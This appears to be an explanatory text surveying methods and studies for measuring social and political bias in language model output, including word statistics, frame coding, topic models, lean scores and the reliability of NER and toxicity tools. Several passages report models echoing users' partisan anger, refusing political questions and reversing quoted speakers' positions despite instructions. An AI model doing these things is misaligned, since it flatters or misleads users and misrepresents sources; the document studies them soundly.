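If "brave" had appeared only four times in one group and twice in the other, the log-odds difference would be almost the same, 0.69, but the z-score would be 0.8. Ranking words by z-score therefore keeps rare words from filling the top of the list. A word that appears only in stories for boys has an infinite log-odds difference. The standard solution is to add a small count to every word in both groups, in proportion to how common the word is in general. This method comes from *Fightin' Words*, a paper on the language of political conflict.

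When 5,000 words are compared, more than 50 would reach a z-score of 2.5 by chance, even though that score looks convincing for a single word. As with names, counting the stories that contain a word is also safer than counting every use, since one story about a brave knight may use "brave" 15 times.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) used such z-scores to compare children's stories generated by the Chinese model Qwen 3. "Forest" and "river" were more typical of stories about boys, while "kitchen" and "garden" were more typical of stories about girls. "Garden" was also more typical of stories about wealthy families than of stories about working-class ones. A list of distinctive words can't show whether the girls were weeding the garden or playing in it, so the researcher still has to read some of the sentences.

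### Fixed categories for frames

Topic models work poorly on headlines because LDA infers topics from words that appear together in the same document, and a ten-word headline contains few such pairs. *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (2020), which fitted a 75-topic model to descriptions of recurring plot devices, left out any with fewer than about 1,000 words. For short political texts, researchers often use fixed categories instead.

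The political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues proposed the most common set of frames, which has 15 that can apply to any policy issue: economics; capacity and resources; morality; fairness and equality; legality and constitutionality; policy evaluation; crime and punishment; security and defence; health and safety; quality of life; cultural identity; public opinion; politics; external regulation and reputation; and "other". For example, "Rent cap would cost Denver 4,000 homes" has an economic frame, while "Rent cap protects the poorest tenants" has a fairness frame.

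Human annotators can assign the frames, as they did for the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of labelled news articles that *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) describes as pioneering. Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo do it for their Pakistani headlines. For each topic and side of the debate, they calculated

frame ratio = headlines with the frame / all headlines

If 600 of 1,000 headlines against a rent cap have an economic frame and 550 have a fairness frame, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.55. They can add up to more than 1 because a headline can have several frames.

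On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on moral frames, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favoured policy frames. All four often used constitutional frames, which the researchers attribute to the influence of Islamic law. A simpler explanation is that several of the topics, such as blasphemy laws, are legal questions. The researchers report that a human check of a 20% sample supported the frame labels, but the only sample size they give, 2,200 headlines, is about 0.5% of the full set.

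Bang and colleagues compared the frames in four models' headlines on same-sex marriage and found them similar overall, with the largest differences in the use of fairness and equality. They compared the models with each other because they saw no reliable way to decide which frames a headline should have. As with entity counts, this comparison can't reveal a preference that all the models share.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) provides a better test of the categories, because the chatbots' slants were known in advance. People discussed a government budget with a chatbot designed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and GPT-4 labelled the frames in the conversations. The three versions used significantly different frames. The liberal one differed from the neutral one mainly in economics and fairness, and the conservative one differed from it mainly in policy evaluation,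 security and health. Frame coding can therefore detect a real political slant, but frames can also differ for other reasons. For example, a model might write more about costs simply because an issue is expensive.

Fixed categories are usually better for comparing many models, languages or years, because "economics" means the same thing in every comparison, while topic 12 from one LDA model may have no counterpart in another. Fixed categories are also better for testing a specific claim. Discovered topics are better for exploration, since they can reveal themes that nobody would have thought to list.

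### Who decides what a topic means

A topic model produces word lists and groups of documents, which a person then has to interpret. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, had OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 complete phrases such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", with matching versions for men and for people in general. They analysed the 450,000 completions with BERTopic. They found 15 clusters whose main words included "rape" or "raped" in output from GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, most of them with more completions about women than about men, and no such clusters from GPT-4 onwards.

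GPT-5's completions about men included a cluster of 1,997 texts that BERTopic labeled "men can get breast". Wyer and colleagues say these texts present breast cancer as a debate about men's rights and feminism. The completions about women had no cluster on the disease. The researchers conclude that safety training has turned open hostility into a subtler harm, in which text about women leaves out women's health.

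A separate program for finding disease names confirmed the difference, detecting breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of the 10,000 about women. The interpretation is much less certain. Even if all 701 were in the cluster, they would make up only 35% of it, so the label seems to describe a minority of the texts. Two of the four words in BERTopic's name for the cluster, "men" and "can", are just the prompt. The paper's example from GPT-5 is a list of questions, such as whether men can get breast cancer or become pregnant, and reads like a guess at what the user wanted. People ask whether men can get breast cancer because the answer is surprising, and they have no reason to ask the same about women.

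Annotators read 23 texts from the cluster and judged none harmful. Wyer and colleagues reply that the harm lies in the overall pattern, not in any single text. But GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men, so the two sets of completions aren't fully comparable. The researchers acknowledge that changes in training data, answer format and filtering could also explain the shift between generations.

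If two people labeled each topic separately, without knowing which group the texts came from, a researcher's expectations would be less likely to shape the labels. They should read a random sample of the documents as well as the topic's main words.

### Themes that a story never names

Writers often learn to "show, don't tell", so a story about racism may never contain the word. Lucy and colleagues tested how badly this affects LDA. They collected 11,600 passages of up to 250 words that readers or study guides had tagged with themes such as gender or education. For passages that one study guide tagged with gender, the main topic from a 50-topic LDA model was "n't, got, say, man, know". Across all the themes, raters considered only 3% of this model's main topics very related to the tag. With more topics, this rose to at most 27%.

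The researchers then had small language models summarise or describe each passage and ran LDA on the new text. The main topic for gender became "societal, women, expectations, norms, men", and raters considered about 60% of the main topics very related to the tag. The figure for paraphrases was 50%, probably because they often kept the concrete details of the original.

In a case study, the researchers applied the method to books associated with American high school English classes. Annotators read 1,645 passages and found 401 that mentioned racial or cultural identity in passing and 198 that discussed it. Ordinary LDA produced one prominent topic about race. The summaries produced two, one about race ("black, racial, white, community, individuals") and one about culture ("cultural, identity, heritage, family, complexities"). Using both, the researchers could find more of the relevant passages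 with no more false alarms. When a language model named the topics directly, its main topics were vague, such as "Identity" and "Family", and differed little between passages that concerned race and passages that didn't.

Some errors came from the summaries. One correctly mentioned a character's Iranian background, but that detail appeared elsewhere in the book, not in the passage. Another left out a racist stereotype that was in the passage. Such omissions are especially serious in a study of bias, because the summarising model may remove what the researcher is looking for. The case study also covered only passages that mention identity explicitly, so it doesn't show how well the method finds racism that a story only implies.

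A story's events can also imply something different about its characters than its wording does. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) scored the traits that a story's events suggest about its main character. In stories by people and by models such as GPT-2, men scored as more intellectual than women. Lucy and Bamman scored the descriptive words in GPT-3's stories and found no such advantage for men. The two studies used different stories, so the method may not be the only reason their results differ.

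A researcher who relies on a language model to find themes can test whether that model treats groups differently. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) had a model identify the themes in people's accounts of their lives, with and without information about the person's demographic group. For each theme and group, the shift is

(accounts with the theme when the model knows the group − accounts with the theme when it doesn't) / all accounts from the group

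Suppose a model finds "resilience" in 70 of 200 women's accounts, and in 90 of the same 200 when the input includes the writers' gender. The shift is (90 − 70) / 200 = 0.10. Since the accounts are identical, the extra 20 come from the model's assumptions about women.

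## Analysing which viewpoints a response presents

A topic model can show that an answer about rent control discusses evictions and new building, but not whether the answer sides with tenants or landlords. Researchers use perspective analysis to find that out, and they can break the analysis into separate questions.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a rent cap would help Denver, and it gives this invented answer:

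> A rent cap would let thousands of families stay in their homes. Cities with caps have fewer evictions, and tenants there move less often. Some landlords claim that construction would slow.

| Question | For the cap | Against the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the viewpoint appear? | Yes | Yes |
| How much space does it get? | 24 words | 7 words |
| What evidence supports it? | Fewer evictions, fewer moves | None |
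| Whose view is it? | Nobody's: the text states it as fact | "Some landlords" |

Researchers also check whether a response endorses a side. For example, a response about a rent cap might never state support for the cap, but present the case for it as fact and the case against it as something landlords "claim". Most readers would take this as support, but a researcher who checked only whether both sides appear would miss it.

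Word counts can mislead too, since one good statistic may persuade more readers than three vague paragraphs. The answer also omits the view that Denver should build public housing instead. As with missing names, a researcher would notice this gap only by comparing the answer with a list of views prepared in advance.

### Similarity to one-sided headlines

Bang and colleagues measured which side a model's headlines resemble more when the prompt doesn't mention a side. For comparison, they also had each model write headlines for and against each of ten policies. These one-sided sets are called anchors because they mark the two ends of a scale.

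The researchers turned every headline into an embedding. For each ordinary headline, they found the most similar headline in the "for" set and the most similar one in the "against" set, then averaged the similarities over all the ordinary headlines:

lean = average similarity to the "for" set − average similarity to the "against" set

If the averages are 0.71 and 0.64, the lean is 0.07 in favour of the policy. The researchers treated a model as neutral on a topic if the difference wasn't significant at the 1% level.

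By this standard, the 11 models were neutral in only 12 of 110 cases. The larger Llama 2 model leaned towards same-sex marriage by 0.23 and reproductive rights by 0.074, but against immigration by 0.14. The larger Falcon model also leaned towards same-sex marriage, but against reproductive rights and immigration. A single left–right score for either model would not show these differences between topics.

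The small number of neutral cases is less striking than it looks because, with 1,000 headlines per topic, even a tiny lean can be statistically significant. The models also wrote the headlines in lists of ten, so the headlines weren't independent. On reproductive rights, five models leaned one way and five the other, by an average of only about 0.03.

The measure also can't distinguish supporting a policy from reporting that it has become law. On same-sex marriage, the smaller Llama 2 model's lean was 0.033, a seventh of the larger one's. Bang and colleagues attribute the difference to headlines about legalisation, which made up 32% of the larger model's headlines and 15% of the smaller one's. Their examples include "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", which is a fact about American law. A model that often reports this fact will seem to favour same-sex marriage.

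Because each model wrote its own anchors, the scale differs from model to model. If a model wrote weak or evasive headlines against same-sex marriage, its ordinary headlines would resemble them less and its lean would grow. Using the same anchors for every model would solve this. A lean of zero would still be ambiguous, because it could come from balanced headlines or from an even mix of partisan ones. Bang and colleagues also acknowledge that two anchors are too few for some issues, such as immigration, where many people want more skilled workers but fewer other migrants.

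### The vocabulary of Congress

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used the language of real politicians to define the two ends of the scale. He collected speeches in the US Congress from 2010 to 2022 and found the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "southern border" and "government spending" for Republicans. He removed phrases that rarely appear in the *New York Times*, since these might be congressional jargon.

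He then had 20 chat models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and compared how often each phrase appeared in the models' text and in each party's speeches. His measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average. The model's lean is

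lean = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

so a negative number means that the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'. Suppose only "gun violence" and "southern border" counted. If Democrats use them in the proportions 80% and 20%, Republicans 20% and 80%, and the model 60% and 40%, the divergences are 0.035 and 0.125, and the lean is −0.09.

All 20 chat models were closer to the Democrats. Six base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, also leaned towards the Democrats, but much less strongly.

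To validate the measure, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political leanings by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. This is good evidence that the measure puts texts in roughly the right order from left to right. The correlation doesn't show that a score of zero is neutral, because it would be the same if every score were shifted by the same amount.

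Zero may not be the neutral point on this measure. Rozado also tested LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, experimental models given extra training on politically slanted text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado suggests that phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, an apolitical text would look mildly Democratic. He calls this speculative because there is no agreed sample of everyday language to test it on.

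### Combining four measures

Vocabulary is one of four parts of Rozado's index. For the second, GPT-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and for the third it labelled the sentiment towards the public figures. The fourth combines three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test. Rozado gave each questionnaire to every model ten times.

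On average, the chat models leaned left on all four parts. Base models leaned slightly left on the first three but scored near the centre on the questionnaires, perhaps because they often answer incoherently.

To combine the four results, Rozado converted each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a model is above or below the average of the models tested, and averaged the four scores. A model with z-scores of −1.2, −0.8, −0.5 and +0.1 would get −0.6. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B and xAI's Grok ranked as the least biased chat models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as the most biased.

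Four different methods agree on the leftward direction, which makes it more convincing than any one of them could, at least for models of that period, which are now out of date. The ranking is less certain because Rozado gave the four methods equal weight, and he notes that a different mix might produce a different order. Like other comparisons between models, the ranking also can't show how far any of them is from neutral.

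### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of whether ChatGPT stays objective when the user's question is slanted. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal one begins "Why are we funding racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

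A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each response on five "axes", or forms of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- **User escalation:** echoing the user's slant and making it stronger
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one legitimate viewpoint, or omitting others, when the user hasn't asked for only one side
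- **Political refusals:** declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason

The grader then gave an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero, so a score of 0.1 is closer to the practical minimum than it seems.

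The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. When they were biased, they mostly gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

Charged liberal questions increased the bias more than charged conservative ones. The models may be readier to agree with angry liberals than with angry conservatives, or the liberal questions may simply be more provocative, in which case a politically neutral model could show the same pattern. For example, the liberal question about the border accuses the government of racism and mentions dying children, while the conservative one proposes sending in the military. OpenAI could check this by asking people from both parties to rate how charged each question is.

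OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses in the sample had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT were the same, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.17% of the political ones, or about one in 575. That rate is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own grader and definition of bias. The test covered only American English text and excluded answers based on web searches.

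### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that are closer to mirror images. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three criteria. "Even-handedness" measures whether the two responses are equally helpful, deep and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. "Opposing perspectives" measures whether a response acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats. The third criterion is whether a response is a refusal.

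| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first reported Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives as 28%, then corrected it to 35% eleven days later, which moved the model from fourth place to second.

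The models weren't all tested under the same conditions. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt told it to be politically even-handed, and Anthropic says that such instructions can make a substantial difference. GPT-5's score of 89% may therefore be a poor measure of ChatGPT as people used it. A missing system prompt can't explain Llama's low score, because Llama was tested with one.

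The test also mainly covers American politics, and it looks at only the first response in a conversation. A model might give two fair opening answers and still drift towards the user's side over the next ten responses.

### Scores for models from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on the company's evaluation of even-handedness, much the same as their predecessors. In May, Anthropic reported in its system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. How often models acknowledge opposing perspectives can therefore still change even when their even-handedness scores are close to the maximum.

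The scores rose again in October, when Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site couldn't find how many pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. If the set still had 1,350 pairs, only about 14 would have failed, which makes it hard to tell good models apart.

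The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, with a grader from another company. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A model that passes 34 of 36 pairs could have a true pass rate of about 82% to 98%, so a test this small can rule out a large bias but can't confirm a rate of 99%. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

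These tests weight every pair equally, regardless of what people ask. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from before the American midterm elections, Anthropic found that about 0.01% of American conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that most people wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. They were much more likely to want help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. A test built from familiar national controversies could miss a bias in those contests, where voters have fewer other sources to check the chatbot's answer against.

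### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a model writes two persuasive essays about a rent cap, one for each side. Both are well argued, but neither mentions any objections. The pair should score well on even-handedness but poorly on opposing perspectives.

If both of Anthropic's scores are simple percentages, at least 35% of Gemini's response pairs passed on even-handedness even though both responses were one-sided. Fewer than 31% of its responses acknowledged the other side, so in at least 38% of pairs neither response did, and only 3% of pairs failed on even-handedness. A user who asks for a persuasive essay may want a one-sided response, but a person who reads only one of the two essays still gets only one side. Whether a model should always supply the other side is a separate question.

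Mentioning both sides doesn't guarantee balance either. Compare two invented sentences:

> Although the cap would protect families, it would cost the city new homes.

> Although the cap would cost the city new homes, it would protect families.

Both answers contain the same two arguments, so both acknowledge an opposing perspective. But the first reads as a case against the cap and the second as a case for it. A model that always put the landlords' argument last could favour landlords in every answer and still get a perfect score for acknowledging opposing perspectives.

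The table shows how three of the criteria would probably apply to four such cases.

| Invented case | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | OpenAI's axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two equally good persuasive essays, one for each side, with no objections | High | Low | Probably no penalty, since the users asked for one side |
| Two balanced-looking answers that both end up favouring the cap | Low, if the grader notices | High | Penalty for asymmetric coverage |
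| Two answers that echo each user's anger equally | High | Low | Penalty for escalation |
| Two polite refusals | Low, since neither answer helps | Low | Penalty for refusal |

The conflict is clearest in the third case, where a chatbot tells both angry liberals and angry conservatives that they are right. It treats the two groups equally but leaves each with a more partisan picture. Anthropic's prompt pairs are better suited to finding a preference for one party, while OpenAI's axes are better suited to finding flattery of the user's politics.

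Measures based on resemblance can give different results from both. If a model accurately quotes a Republican senator on the "southern border" and then refutes the senator's argument, the quotation shifts Rozado's phrase count towards the Republicans. OpenAI's grader could penalise the same answer for covering the opposing side more fully.

### Drift towards the centre

When a model summarises or rewrites a text, researchers can use the original as a baseline, which they lack when the model answers an open question. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, analysed summaries of 20,344 news articles on five American issues and found a pro-Democratic tilt, strongest on gun control and healthcare. *Frame In, Frame Out* compared 27 systems and found that several language models framed the news in their summaries more often than human writers did.

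*Left, Right, or Center?*, a study from January 2026, tested nine models in two ways. The models first labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right, and the researchers compared the labels with those from AllSides. The articles were evenly divided among the three labels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time. Most of the models labelled too many articles as centre.

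The models then summarised another 1,000 articles four times each, with instructions to be faithful to the original, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the summaries. The table shows how often its label matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the original article's label.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
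| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |

Most of the failures were summaries that Gemini labelled centre instead of left or right. The researchers conclude that models tend towards the centre both when they label text and when they write it, and suggest cautious safety training as a possible cause.

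The evidence for drift in the writing is weaker than the evidence for drift in the labels, because Gemini was one of the models that labelled too many articles as centre, and it would probably have mislabelled some left-leaning and right-leaning summaries the same way. The figures for faithful summaries have the same problem. Gemini's labels for full articles often differed from AllSides's, so they would also have differed for summaries that preserved the slant perfectly.

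The differences between models are hard to attribute to the grader, though. Gemini recognised 83% of Grok's right-leaning summaries but 7% of Qwen's, so Qwen's must have been much less recognisably right-wing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on even-handedness in Anthropic's test, but here it succeeded with 85% of left-leaning summaries and only 61% of right-leaning ones. It may write milder text for the right, or Gemini may be worse at recognising right-leaning text. Both results could also be correct, because responses can match in depth and evidence but differ in how partisan they sound.

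### Articles built from mixed opinions

Researchers can control the balance of viewpoints more exactly by supplying the viewpoints themselves. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave seven models ten invented interview statements on each of 31 American political topics and had the models write news articles. The split between left-wing and right-wing speakers ranged from 1:9 to 9:1. GPT-4o classified each of the 10,850 articles as left, neutral or right, based on its headline, quotations and narrative.

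When the speakers were evenly split, an average of only 11% of the articles were neutral. Mixtral had the highest share, at 23.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest, at 6.5%. However, the prompt described the model as a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality" and allowed it to take any position. The 11% therefore measures how often models stay neutral when they are allowed to take sides, which most newspapers wouldn't let a news reporter do.

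Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt didn't cause the bias, because the models differed from one another and the articles weren't evenly divided between left, neutral and right. But every model received the same permission, so neither finding shows what would have happened without it. Yoo and Shin acknowledge elsewhere that a different role might have changed the results. Running the same experiment with an instruction to be neutral would settle the question.

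The permission didn't favour either side, so it can't easily explain a lean in one direction. To measure this, Yoo and Shin looked at articles in which one side's speakers were outnumbered:

persistence = share of left-leaning articles when the left is outnumbered − share of right-leaning articles when the right is outnumbered

If a model takes the left's side in 35% of the first group and the right's side in 10% of the second, the score is 0.25. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.254 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.161, so both sided with an outnumbered left more often than with an outnumbered right. GPT-4o scored −0.008, which is effectively zero.

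When Yoo and Shin made GPT-4o pick one of two statements, it chose the left-wing one 98% of the time, yet 47% of its articles leaned right. The forced choice would have been a very poor guide to how GPT-4o used other people's opinions in an article.

The most serious finding is that 33–38% of quotations reversed the speaker's political side, according to GPT-4o's labels, even though Yoo and Shin had told the models to quote speakers without distorting their meaning. For example, a speaker who said that rent caps discourage building might be quoted as praising them for keeping families together. Such an article could give both sides equal space and still misrepresent what the speakers think. In DeepSeek-R1's articles, 67% of the reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one, compared with 52% in GPT-4o's.

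A reversal rate of over a third is high enough to need checking. The models also reversed explicit opinions more often than implicit ones, although explicit opinions should be harder to misunderstand. Yoo and Shin checked GPT-4o's labels against two people's and found close agreement, but only for one model's articles about immigration. Because they have the original statements, they could also use a simple program to compare each quotation with its source and have people read the ones that don't match.

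## Checking the tools that produce the scores

A named entity recognition tool that works poorly in Arabic can make Arab places seem rarer in a text than they are. Errors in other tools can distort toxicity scores and political ratings too, so researchers need to know how often a tool is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some groups than others.

### How missed names become a bias

Suppose a model's stories mention Western and Arab characters 100 times each, and the NER software finds 95% of the Western names and 80% of the Arab ones. The researcher counts 95 and 80, so Western characters seem to have 54% of the mentions (95/175) instead of 50%.

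The share of true cases that a tool finds is its recall. Dividing each count by the recall for that group restores the equal split, since 95/0.95 and 80/0.80 are both 100. Software also labels some words that aren't names, so the full correction is

estimated mentions = mentions found × precision / recall

where precision is the share of the tool's finds that are correct.

The corrected count is only as accurate as the estimate of recall. If the 80% comes from 100 mentions that someone checked by hand, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and the corrected count anywhere from 91 to 111. Recall also depends on the kind of text, so a figure from news articles may be wrong for fairy tales. The correction adjusts only the total, so if the software mostly misses names in angry dialogue, the average tone of the 80 mentions it found will still be too positive.

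### Name detection by group and language

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested five named entity recognition models on 139 years of American baby names, in sentences such as "Charlotte is a person". The models failed to recognise women's names as people more often than men's. One of them, Flair, labelled Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria and Madison as places. In a later version of one spaCy model, the error rate rose about twice as much for women's names as for men's.

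In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) put 123 first names into identical sentences. The table shows how often three models recognised some of the names as people.

| Names typical of | spaCy, small | spaCy, large | ELMo-based model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 77% | 93% | 91% |
| White women | 56% | 96% | 91% |
| Black men | 35% | 78% | 90% |
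| Black women | 30% | 89% | 89% |
| Muslim women | 43% | 83% | 81% |

In a text that mentioned White men and Black women equally often, the small spaCy model would detect two and a half times as many mentions of White men. The ELMo-based model, which builds each word from its letters, had much smaller gaps between groups. These versions are now obsolete, but the table shows that the choice of software can change which group gets the worst results.

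Later tests have found different patterns of error. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) examined tools that remove names from medical records, and all of them detected women's names at least as reliably as men's. Accuracy differed more clearly by race and by how popular a name was. In *Camellia*, Naous and colleagues had language models extract entities from paragraphs in nine Asian languages. The models often extracted local entities more accurately than Western ones, the reverse of the earlier result for Arabic. The gaps were often 10 to 20 percentage points in the Asian languages, but mostly 1 to 5 points in English. Researchers therefore can't apply a correction measured in one language to another.

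Using a language model for NER doesn't remove the problem. *Universal NER v2* (2026) gave three models the same written guidelines as its human annotators. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 score of 0.50 against the human labels, compared with 0.74 between two people. In one set of English sentences, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 mini marked 1,262. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30–60% fewer entities than people did. Someone who used such a model to compare English and Korean answers could find many more names in English even if the answers were translations of each other. Some errors concern conventions, such as whether a country counts as a place or an organisation, and better prompts would probably help. The models did best on people's names.

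A published accuracy score may not apply to a new kind of text. SpaCy's German model has an advertised F1 score of 85 out of 100, but *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025) found that it detected only 76% of the people and 12% of the organisations in historical documents.

Recent software still misses names. According to *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of a sample of criminal cases, and GABRIEL, a tool running on GPT-5.4, did so in 22.8%. Both tools may still find most names. A tool that finds each name with a probability of 95% will miss at least one in 64% of cases that contain 20 names.

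### Wrong labels and missing labels

Once software has found a name, a second tool may guess the person's gender or race. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) ran one such tool, gender-guesser, on the names of 4.5 million scientists. The tool assigned a gender to about 90% of Italian, English and German names but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean and Thai ones. A researcher who dropped the unlabelled names would lose most of the East Asian people before comparing women with men.

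Wrong labels, by contrast, mix the groups together, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose 80% of Black voters and 40% of White voters are Democrats, a gap of 40 points. If 30% of the people a tool labels Black are White, and 10% of those it labels White are Black, the tool's two groups will be 68% and 44% Democratic, a gap of 24 points.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested how well three language models and seven traditional tools infer race, using 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated theirs. When each voter was given a single race label, every tool understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters, by 36% to 65%. A statistical method that uses each voter's probability of belonging to each race came within 0.03 of the true gap. This method is harder to apply to fictional characters because the probabilities are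 based on where a voter lives as well as their surname, and characters usually have no address.

Claude Haiku seemed accurate in this study partly because it labelled only half the voters. When the researchers limited a traditional tool to the half of voters it labelled with the highest confidence, that tool was more accurate than Claude. An accuracy score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of names the tool left unlabelled.

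Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), a small open model called Zephyr labelled 500 tweets as hateful or not. It labelled 43% as hateful, which was the correct share, but it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. If only 10% of a second set of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 28%, and the measured difference between the two sets would be 15 points instead of 33.

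### What a Perspective score means

Such problems can spread far when a whole field relies on one tool, as with Perspective API. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, mainly to help publishers and websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away. But as Hartmann and colleagues explain, the people who labelled the training examples could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. The tool was therefore trained on a broader definition of toxicity than its users had in mind.

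The score reflects the software's confidence that a comment is toxic, scaled as if half of all comments were toxic. It doesn't measure how severe the comment is or what share of readers would object to it. Suppose the scaling works perfectly, so that when half the comments in a set are toxic, 70% of those scoring 0.7 are toxic. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers are toxic, an answer with the same score has just an 11% chance of being toxic. In many studies, researchers have nevertheless counted everything above a cut-off such as 0.7 as toxic.

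Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation did not mention this limit. An insult after that point would not have affected the score.

### How it became a standard for language models

Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In 2020 it became part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them offensively, and later of HELM, Stanford's widely used set of model tests. Of the 241 papers Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training text. Another 83 mainly compared other classifiers with it, and 18 were critiques.

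Using one tool for both filtering and evaluation makes its errors hard to see. Perspective tends to score African-American English as toxic. If a developer uses it to filter training text, the text will contain less of that dialect, and the model will probably produce less of it. The model's toxicity score then improves, even if its output is no less hostile to anyone.

### Errors on identities, dialects and languages

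In Jigsaw's own early tests of Perspective, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores because they named an identity. Jigsaw published the finding and held a public competition to reduce the problem. Later studies found that Perspective also flagged reclaimed slurs too often and missed hatred expressed indirectly. A bias measurement that relies on Perspective can therefore count a respectful biography as toxic because it mentions a man's sexuality, and count a politely worded attack on gay people as harmless.

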